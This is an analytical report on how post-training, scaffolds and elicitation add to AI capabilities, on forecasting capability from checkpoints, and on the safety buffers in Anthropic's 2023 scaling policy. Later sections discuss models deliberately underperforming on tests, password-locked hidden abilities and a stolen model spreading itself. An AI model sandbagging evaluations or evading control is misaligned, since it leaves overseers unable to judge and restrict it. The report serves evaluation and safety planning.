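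Most of the points in the table's third column required both the training and the extra tokens. Ord explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens, because nobody had trained it to use them. Ord's figures are a good guide to what a user loses by keeping a reasoning model's answers short, but they don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic could have skipped the training.

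### A better model with less training compute

Developers acted as if post-training had become the better use of resources. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. It still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as programming and search. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, partly because post-training one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

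Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the change with invented round numbers, in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with only $20 million of pretraining. This tenfold saving in pretraining seems to come from the same kind of estimate as the compute-equivalent gain for o1, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

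According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. So the leading models got much better with only modest increases in training compute. But these figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and some of that paid for the experiments that made post-training work.

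The compute used for post-training also grew. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI expected such growth to end within about a year and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether reasoning models had affected the overall pace of progress. It used four measures: Epoch AI's index of general capability, METR's time horizon, an index built from maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part.

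On the first three measures, the most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. But it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

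The timing is consistent with reasoning training having caused the acceleration, but reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and heavier use of compute at answering time all arrived within a few months of one another, and Epoch AI says its data can't cleanly separate their effects. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, which makes training easier.

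### Which models share a base?

The cleanest way to measure how much post-training contributed would be to compare models with the same pretraining but different post-training. Companies rarely say which of their models share the same pretraining.

Anthropic has come closest. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 (an informal name for the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet) and 3.7 came in post-training, and that a larger base model was still on the way. This supports the assumption that Epoch AI and Ord made about the Claude pair, although Amodei gave no figures.

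The evidence for OpenAI comes from a later release, GPT-5.5 (codenamed "Spud"), which the company launched on 23 April 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports. The Next Web (2026) described GPT-5.5 as the first base model that the company had retrained in full since GPT-4.5. The programming podcast CoRecursive quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Spud "a new base, a new pre-train" and the result of about two years of research.

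According to The Next Web, OpenAI made GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in less than a year without fully retraining a base model. If so, that would be the longest known series of improvements that came mainly from post-training. But Brockman's remark confirms only that GPT-5.5 had a new base, not that the five earlier models shared one, and models that weren't "fully retrained" could still have had extra pretraining along the way.

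OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-6 Astra. When Stratechery asked in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pretrained model, Brockman declined to discuss its internal details but said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction of a return to larger runs. Outsiders don't know how long the run lasted or how OpenAI divided it between stages, so they can't say how much of Astra's improvement came from pretraining.

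Open models are better documented but complicated in other ways. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 would miss some of the benefit of reasoning training because, as Epoch AI points out, V3 had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier reasoning model. The newsletter Interconnects gives a simpler case. The developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining. However, Interconnects counts mid-training as part of post-training. Developers often count it as pretraining, and might therefore divide those 13 points differently.

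### Evidence that pretraining still matters

This doesn't mean pretraining had stopped working. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum discussion, points out that GPT-4.5 was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It disappointed people because they compared it with newer models, some of which, unlike GPT-4.5, had been trained to reason.

Developers also had a practical reason to delay much larger runs. A researcher at Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. By his estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He thought it would have been irresponsible to commit around half of them to one run for three months. A shortage of chips could therefore explain much of the pause, whether or not larger runs would have been worthwhile.

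Pretraining was also getting more efficient. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a study that compared the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found that the compute needed for a given result kept falling, mainly because the data improved. The study worked at a small scale, so it may not describe the largest models, but it shows why a developer can improve a base model without spending more.

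Better pretraining also seems to raise the level that post-training can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses data from many post-trained models to estimate the top score achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. This upper limit rises consistently with compute, but the raw scores of base models often don't, so a larger base model may look no better than a smaller one until post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning. As further pretraining yields smaller reductions in loss, it also adds less to the final result.

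*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that post-training can only bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Interconnects leans the same way, noting that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can achieve more than ordinary fine-tuning on millions of worked examples, which would be surprising if the model were learning maths from scratch. But it also cites research in which models learned new skills in post-training, and says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. The stronger claim is therefore unproven, and it may be impossible to test on a model trained on most of the internet.

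Even if the strong version were true, it wouldn't settle how much progress each stage caused. An unused ability in a base model doesn't improve scores until post-training brings it out. Both stages are then necessary for the result, so it can't be divided neatly between them.

### Why there is no single percentage

Suppose a company improves both its pretraining and its post-training, then tests all four combinations of old and new. The scores here are invented:

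| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Old pretraining** | 10 | 25 |
| **New pretraining** | 20 | 60 |

The score rises by 50 points in total, from 10 to 60. If the company counts pretraining first, pretraining raises the score from 10 to 20 and post-training adds the other 40 points. If it counts post-training first, post-training raises the score from 10 to 25 and pretraining adds the other 35. So pretraining contributed either 20% or 70% of the gain, and both calculations are correct. They differ because pretraining alone adds 10 points and post-training alone adds 15, while the remaining 25 appear only when the company has both.

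One convention is to average the two orders, which gives pretraining 22.5 points and post-training 27.5. Economists call these averages Shapley values. They treat both stages alike and always add up to the total, but they split the shared 25 points equally, and no experiment could show that this split is correct.

The answer also depends on the scale. In the same example, new pretraining multiplies the score by 2 with the old post-training and by 2.4 with the new. On a log scale, which measures improvement in multiples instead of points, pretraining's share of the sixfold improvement is 39% or 49%, a much narrower range than 20% to 70%. Converting the scores into training compute would give another answer. Benchmark scores have no natural scale, so none of these choices is the right one.

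A real case shows the opposite pattern, in which two improvements partly replace each other. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose makers gave further post-training to Qwen3.5-397B, a model released by another developer. They also tested Fusion, a method that uses about four times as much computation to answer each question. Their reported averages imply these four scores:

| | One pass | With Fusion |
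|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5 as released** | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| **After further post-training** | 71.9 | 73.9 |

Fusion adds 6.1 points to the original model but only 2.0 to the further-trained one. The further training adds 6.8 points without Fusion and 2.7 with it. The two fix some of the same failures, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the combined gain.

The Claude comparison has the same difficulty. Ord first measured the gain from training at the old answer length, then credited the rest to longer reasoning. Reversing the order would require scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning at the longer length, which don't exist. If the extra tokens had helped it very little, the reversed order would give training most of the credit. Without those scores, nobody can calculate both extreme answers or their average.

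For whole generations of models, the gaps are larger. Roughly speaking, GPT-4.5 added pretraining without reasoning training, and GPT-5 added reasoning training to a smaller model. GPT-5.5 combined a new base with modern post-training, but by then OpenAI had also spent most of a year improving its post-training. To fill in the table properly, OpenAI would have to apply the same post-training to an old and a new base, and it would have little commercial reason to publish the results.

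### Which gains could a developer have watched?

For a developer hoping for an early warning, the stage at which each gain appeared matters more than how much it contributed to the total. The better-documented gains are below. Those measured in points can't be compared with those measured in multiples of compute.

| Gain | Size | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, in METR's tests | 26 points | In the developer's own training |
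| Reasoning training of early models, with longer thinking | About 10 times the compute | In the developer's own training, plus a larger token budget |
| WebGPT's use of a browser | Over 13 times the compute | In further training by the developer |
| Step-by-step prompting of PaLM | Over 9 times the compute | After training, with the same weights |
| LATS scaffold with GPT-3.5 | Over 10 times the compute | After training, with the same weights |
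| Further post-training of Qwen3.5 | 6.8 points | After release, by another developer |

As far as outsiders can tell, reasoning training did more to speed up progress since 2023 than anything else in the table. Developers still had checkpoints to test during that training, so only someone who stopped monitoring after pretraining would have missed its effect.

Loss on ordinary text would have been a particularly poor measure of progress after pretraining. *Information Capacity* (2025) reports that post-training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, and that the more sophisticated post-training of recent models has a larger effect. A developer tracking this loss would therefore have seen its models appear to get worse while they were learning to solve harder problems. Ranking models by training compute would also have been misleading, since GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

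Testing checkpoints during post-training would have worked much better, if the tests allowed long enough answers. By Ord's figures, a test that limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its predecessor's answer length would have shown only 6 of the 34 points it gained on MATH level 5, and 4 of the 49 on Mock AIME. A developer can avoid setting the limit too low by testing with the largest token budget it can afford, though users may later pay for larger ones.

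This evidence probably underrepresents gains made after release. Researchers publish the prompts and scaffolds that raise benchmark scores, but someone who builds a better hacking agent for criminal use has a strong reason to keep it secret. Outsiders also had less time to work on each model as releases became more frequent. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model for only a few months, and people could usually get better results by switching to its successor. If developers slowed their releases, outsiders would have longer to improve each model, and more of the progress might come from work that developers can't watch.

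## Can tests on a checkpoint predict what later work will unlock?

Tests on a checkpoint can predict much of what later work will unlock, if that work uses techniques the testers already have. The main reply to the objection is therefore that a developer should work as hard to draw out a checkpoint's capabilities as others will later work on the finished model. Gains that would otherwise have come as a surprise after release then appear while the developer can still stop the training run.

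Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which a better scaffold greatly raised a model's test score. In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. If the original testers had built that scaffold, they would have found the ability at once. But nobody can build every scaffold that outsiders might, so researchers have looked for easier ways to tell what a model will later be able to do.

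### Fine-tuning checkpoints to see further ahead

On some tasks, models score no better than chance until a certain point in pretraining, then start to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict that point using only models that were still near chance. They found that a model fine-tuned on the task starts to improve earlier in pretraining than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and that more fine-tuning examples make the improvement start earlier still.

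Their method extends this pattern to smaller amounts of data. They fine-tune a series of checkpoints on different amounts of data, D, and estimate the pretraining loss, E, at which scores begin to rise for each amount. They then fit the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants, and extrapolate it to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a prompted model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

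Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion. The prediction was close on all four benchmarks they tried. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It predicted the improvement from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that improvement on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on tests of common sense and grammar.

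If the model's size is fixed, the compute used in a run grows in proportion to the text processed, so a developer might get a warning a quarter or half of the way through. However, one of the predictions on GSM8K failed even though an earlier and a later one succeeded. Snell and colleagues also tried a much harder programming benchmark, on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored close to zero. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to start succeeding, but no LLaMA 2 model that large existed to test this.

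The method predicts what more pretraining will do for a prompted model. It doesn't predict the effect of a new scaffold or months of reinforcement learning, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less on agent tasks, which combine many skills. The first step, fine-tuning the checkpoint, may matter more for the objection than the forecast does, because it shows the developer something the checkpoint can do after later training but can't do when prompted.

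### Predicting agents from simpler tests

Agent tests are slower and more expensive to run than multiple-choice and short programming tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) asked whether the cheaper tests could substitute for agent tests. They collected 77 models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in those scores. The first number, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone.

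If S stands for these three numbers and E now stands for the model's error rate on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues assume that σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α, where σ is a sigmoid curve that keeps the error rate between 0 and 1. They estimate β and α from weaker models, then use a stronger model's S to predict its error rate. They report that they precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

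They used the same approach to predict how much step-by-step prompting would help as models improved, again using only weak models. With results from enough models, a tester could forecast that a technique will start to help later, even if it does nothing for an early checkpoint.

She would need to know about the technique, though. Ruan and colleagues recommend testing 10 to 20 models with and without it, and before anyone had thought of step-by-step prompting, there were no such results to fit. Their data also predates reasoning models, which changed how much ability developers get from the same pretraining.

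### Counting rare successes

Since 2025, several studies have used a simpler sign, which is whether a model ever succeeds when it gets many attempts. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. To estimate it, they sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of what the model can reach at all.

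Reinforcement learning builds on rare successes, so pass@k may show where it will help. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to predict which of several fine-tuned models will do best after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

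The method seems to work especially well for factual knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of factual questions. The later models did much better with up to 64 attempts per question, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. Apparently, most of the newly accessible facts were already in the earlier models' weights, and many attempts per question would have found them.

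However, a checkpoint's pass@k doesn't set an upper limit on what later training can achieve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning on a checkpoint also raised its pass@32 on school maths problems, so the trained model could reach answers that the checkpoint rarely or never produced in 32 attempts. *What Broke & Why* explains that pass@k can also fall, because a model that commits to its best approach may stop trying the unlikely ones that occasionally worked.

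Predicting which particular tasks will improve is harder. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 post-training runs based on two small maths models, using competition problems that the original models solved occasionally, but in less than about a tenth of attempts. The same problems tended to improve across independent runs. A perfect predictor of what the runs had in common would have had a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain on each problem. The original model's success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Even the best signal or combination of signals available before training explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation, respectively.

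A model that another group had already post-trained from the same base was a better guide. Its gains correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 for one base and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when Duan used separate samples to measure the starting scores. Gains on one base were a poor guide to gains on the other, so a developer can't rely on results from its previous model. The best way to find out what post-training will add to a checkpoint may be to post-train a copy of it, though Duan's results don't show whether a short trial would predict a much longer run.

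The final score matters more than the gain for a capability threshold, and it was easier to predict. The signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, mainly because problems that were easier before training tended to stay easier.

Duan left out problems that the original model never solved, which are the cases where an evaluator would be most tempted to report that an ability is absent. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate is 0.1%, an evaluator who makes 256 attempts has a 77% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts and can recognise a success has a more than 99% chance of finding one.

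### Forecasting with low and high elicitation

A forecaster can make separate predictions for different levels of elicitation instead of trying to guess a single level. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this for agent benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their low forecast used 17 models in a simple scaffold with three tools, up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Their high forecast also included the best public results from other people's scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

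The forecast has two steps. A straight line predicts the leading models' Elo ratings from their release dates. These ratings come from a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score. When Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past results for leading models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. They then made these forecasts:

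| | Score in January 2026, low | Score in January 2026, high | Date of reaching 90%, low | Date of reaching 90%, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, someone relying on the simple scaffold would have expected the same milestone almost two years later. The dates are very uncertain. Even the high forecast on this benchmark had a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027.

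Pimpale and colleagues think the gap is smaller on Cybench probably because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on that benchmark. A "high" forecast includes only elicitation that someone has already done and published, so for a dangerous skill that nobody has worked on in public, the two forecasts could be almost the same and both be far too low.

Later scores suggest that the low forecast for software was too cautious. The scores quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, both released before January 2026, were all well above 54%. The comparison is imperfect because those scores may have come from better scaffolds than the simple one. But Pimpale and colleagues had warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning training and that progress might speed up.

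### Stable rankings and unstable scores

A forecast may correctly predict which of two systems is better while badly misjudging how good either one is. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found this pattern across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The aim was to save money by running agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting the full result. In one test, Ndzomga left out all data from one scaffold when choosing the tasks and fitting the predictions, then predicted the results of agents that used that scaffold.

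With the best method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings of agents had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate. Ndzomga measured them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 when the data could include other agents with the same scaffold, but 0.65 when the scaffold was new. On one web-browsing benchmark it was below zero, although the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90.

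Predictions can rank agents correctly even if each prediction is wrong by a different amount. Suppose three agents would really score 20%, 40% and 60%, and a forecaster predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. The ranking is perfect, but R² is −0.75. If the capability threshold is 50%, the forecaster will conclude that all three agents are below it, when one is above.

A developer deciding whether a checkpoint is close to a capability threshold therefore needs the absolute score, and Ndzomga advises against using the cheaper method for absolute claims about capability. A ranking can help if people already know that a more capable model is safe. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tested its fine-tuned gpt-oss model against o3. But a company has no stronger reference model for its newest and strongest model, and a better scaffold may later make a reference model dangerous too.

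Ndzomga's result is also limited to whether a few tasks rank complete agents, each a model with its scaffold, in the same order as the full benchmark. It doesn't show that models keep their order when all of them move to a new scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured that more directly and found that agreement was high on some benchmarks and very low on others.

Some benchmarks can't support either kind of prediction because the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a data-retrieval benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, collected every page of results and submitted the answer. The leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a set of fixed rules with no language model scored 96.8. The automatic scorer also checked the form of the answer but not whether the values were true.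 A developer can easily catch the scaffold problem before basing a forecast on the score by running the scaffold with a very weak model or none at all.

### When a failed test limits the risk

A developer may want to go beyond a forecast and argue that nobody will be able to do a certain kind of harm with a model. For misuse, it can have a team of testers play the part of the attackers. If the team can't cause the harm in a realistic test, the developer infers that weaker attackers can't either. This inference is reasonable under three conditions:

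1. The testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting the model to do the task. A hundred full-time specialists could probably outdo any lone terrorist, for example.
2. The model, the available techniques and the setting stay the same as in the test.
3. When techniques do improve, the developer tests again and can still restrict the model. This requires the weights to stay secure on its own computers.

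The second condition is the difficult one for a checkpoint. Over the following years, the whole research community may work on ways to improve the model, and no team of testers can match all of that work. The developer can deal with this by running new tests at short intervals, so that testers can read the same published research as the attackers. But the original test covers only the first interval, and if someone publishes or steals the weights, later tests can reveal a danger that the developer can no longer remove.

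The argument is harder to make when the model might perform below its ability, whether deliberately or because it imitates people when a different approach would work better. Fine-tuning can correct this if three further conditions hold: the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as on the real test, the scoring penalises underperformance, and the training removes it. In the experiments with password-locked models, artificially hidden abilities often came back after very little training. But people can't always demonstrate the best approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could have made them worse. A model might also learn over weeks of work, which would take too long for its developer to reproduce in training.

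Barnett and Thiergart counter that when a model fails a test, the result is still only a lower bound on its abilities. For example, a model that can partly do each component of a dangerous task might learn the missing pieces from material in its context. They accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse. But they doubt that current tests meet the first condition, because a state may have specialists that a developer can't match, and the state's abilities are secret.

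These two positions are more compatible than they look, because a developer can have good evidence that a particular group of attackers won't manage a particular task in the next few months, but that evidence can't establish a permanent limit on what the weights can do. Testing often falls well short of supporting even the first claim. Starace notes that for its study of time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. METR treats the results as reasonable lower bounds.

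### How much unused ability is left?

If today's models have little undiscovered ability, tests that use good current methods will give a nearly accurate picture of what they can do. Safety researchers argued about this in 2025, after the release of GPT-5.

Those who think the reserve is small argue that developers have already used reinforcement learning to bring out most of what was easy to reach, so the reserve has probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. They accept that models may still underperform on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, so they suggest assuming that better elicitation could raise a model's performance on those tasks to its level on tasks like those it practised in training. They also ask their opponents to name a useful task that a current model fails but could do with a better scaffold. They say that when models fail on unfamiliar code, the cause usually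 looks like poor reasoning, which a scaffold can't fix.

The other side replies that nobody could have named most of GPT-3's later uses when it came out. People keep discovering what a model can do as they study it, and companies now replace models before anyone has studied them for long. If researchers learn much more about using today's models over the next three years, as has happened with earlier models, a failure to think of examples now is weak evidence that none exist.

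Both sides drew support from the fact that companies put more effort into some tasks than others. Anthropic earns a great deal from programming and has worked hard on Claude Code. Far less work has gone into simulations of running a shop, or into scaffolds for using a computer through its screen. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, it thought many of Claude's mistakes probably came from a lack of scaffolding. Others answered that models are worse at such work, so the mistakes don't show how much ability is hidden.

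Results since then support each side in a different area. METR found that Claude Code and a plain loop performed about equally, which suggests that better scaffolds would add little on ordinary software tasks. AISI's longer hacking runs and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that large gains were still available elsewhere, although some of Astra's gain came only from removing a handicap. Part of the disagreement is about cost. Some who think little capability is left to unlock exclude very expensive runs, though they concede that such runs might match the performance of models released 6 to 12 months later. Excluding those runs is more reasonable when predicting what businesses will do than when predicting what attackers will do.

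One proposed test is to take the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago and see whether maximum effort with current methods can bring them up to today's level. If it can't, most recent progress has come from better models. If an old model comes close in some field, its original tests missed much of what it could do in that field. A developer could run this test on its own saved checkpoints to learn how wrong its earlier conclusions were.

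### Which later gains a developer can anticipate

How well developers can predict the gain from a technique depends mainly on whether they can already try it, or something close to it, on a checkpoint.

| Later gain | What the developer can do now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts, tools and scaffolds | Try the best ones | How much someone could gain by adapting them to one target |
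| Larger token budgets | Measure success at several budgets and extend the curve | Where the curve levels off |
| More developer post-training | Count rare successes and post-train a copy | Tasks with no successes so far |
| Fine-tuning by outsiders | Fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as possible | The effect of better data or a larger budget |
| A known technique that needs a stronger model | Measure how its benefit grows across weaker models | Whether the trend will continue |
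| A new database or laboratory tool | Build a rough version, or have a person supply its results | Whether anyone will build it, and how well the model will use it |
| A technique that nobody has invented | Look at the size of past surprises | Its size, its timing and the tasks it will affect |

The last row differs in kind from the others. Someone testing GPT-4 in 2023 could have sampled it many times on hard maths problems and found occasional successes. Those successes would have suggested that a better training method had something to build on, but they would not have shown that reasoning training would work, when it would arrive or how far it would go. Past gains might help a developer estimate how often such methods are invented, but not whether the next one will arrive during this model's lifetime.

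Barnett and Thiergart point out that an improvement in elicitation can raise precursor skills and dangerous ones at the same time, so a developer waiting for the precursor might first see it in a model that already has the dangerous skill.

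## How large a safety buffer do developers leave?

Anthropic has given the clearest figure. In 2023, it aimed to act while a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data) was still a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. Its planned testing intervals could leave as little as a factor of 1.5 for gains made after training. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 because it couldn't confidently measure how far a model was from the dangerous level, and its current policy has no fixed buffer.

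### What the buffer has to absorb

A developer can leave room for capability gains after training even if it can't predict them. It picks a trigger, a test result some way below the dangerous level, and strengthens its safeguards or stops training when a model reaches it. The buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level has to cover gains from any training that happens before the next test or while testers work. Only the rest is available for gains from better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning that people develop later, so a developer that sizes its buffer for training alone may have very little left for them.

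A testing schedule based on compute also misses improvements to a finished model. If the weights don't change, effective compute measured during pretraining doesn't grow, so even much better scaffolds don't trigger a new test. The developer can fix this by also testing every few months with the latest techniques. The buffer then has to cover only the gains made between rounds of tests, provided the developer still controls every copy of the model.

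Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer in 2023 because cheap enhancements keep increasing a model's capabilities after its developer has tested it. METR wanted a buffer for the same reason, but its experiment on GPT-4 is little help in deciding how large the buffer should be, because there is no simple way to convert points on METR's tasks into a multiple of training compute.

### Anthropic's rules in 2023

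Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping models into AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

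Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger below the level of real concern, aiming for a buffer of 6 times effective compute. If a model triggered a test before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

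Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as level 3 if it had the dangerous capabilities already, or could gain them through extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work could include the best fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts that Anthropic knew of. Safety training therefore could not keep a model at level 2 if someone could undo it for less than 1% of the training cost.

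Anthropic recognised that a partly trained model may look less capable than it will soon be. It promised to do some fine-tuning before testing models partway through a training run, and relied on the safety buffer to cover the remaining gap. It said it might switch to full fine-tuning at higher safety levels.

A fourfold interval can also cover most of a single run. If the data and methods stay the same, a developer who tests a quarter of the way through need not test again until the end, unless the three-month limit comes first. The policy therefore gave Anthropic a few snapshots of a run rather than continuous monitoring.

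### How much room was left for later gains?

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the trigger at 100. A model that scores just under the trigger passes, and its developer may train it to almost 400 units before the next test. At that point, the dangerous level is about 1.5 times the model's effective compute.

In general, if the buffer is B and effective compute has grown by a factor g since the last test the model passed, the remaining margin is B/g. A later enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of G keeps the model below the dangerous level only if G is smaller than B/g. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than 5 times the training compute on some benchmark, so take G = 5:

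| Growth since the last test passed | Effective compute | Remaining margin | Equivalent after a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 times | 500 |
| Doubled | 200 | 3 times | 1,000 |
| Almost quadrupled | 400 | 1.5 times | 2,000 |

A single fivefold gain leaves the model in the first row just below the dangerous level but takes the model in the last row to more than three times that level. Testing the final version before release therefore matters a great deal. A model that passes that test has the full sixfold margin, while one that finished training shortly before its next test was due may have only a quarter of that. All three rows assume a model that barely passed. One that was far below the trigger would have more room.

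The margin of 1.5 is a calculation from Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests, and it never presented the margin as an allowance for later enhancements. If the model's effective compute grew by another 20% during testing, the margin would fall to 1.25. Anthropic did consider later enhancements when it wrote that higher levels of risk might call for tests at every doubling, or for a larger buffer because of the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation.

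Comparing 1.5 with 5 is rough, partly because gains depend heavily on the task. Minerva's fine-tuning produced a far larger gain in maths than in science, and nobody has published a comparable figure for building a biological weapon. A method that gives a fivefold gain on a programming benchmark could give a much smaller gain, or none, on the dangerous task.

The tests already include some elicitation, so only gains beyond it count against the buffer. If the testers' own prompts and scaffolds had captured a factor of 3 out of the 5, a factor of 5/3, or about 1.67, would remain, which is slightly more than the buffer of 1.5. If they had captured a factor of 4, the remaining factor of 1.25 would be within the buffer.

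The comparison also depends on how quickly gains arrive. If a developer tests every three months, only a gain that arrives within a few months can surprise it. If an enhancement takes two years to appear, the developer will have run many rounds of tests by then. Later tests don't help if someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic acknowledged a small risk that a stolen level 3 model could survive and spread by itself after new advances in post-training, and said the size of those advances was hard to estimate.

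The calculation shows that the 2023 rules left ample room for a typical gain only if the developer tested close to the end of training. In an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in about ten weeks and by a factor of 6 in about ten months.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

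Anthropic replaced the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. In a review published with the new version, it listed several ways it had fallen short of its own rules. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer. Its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

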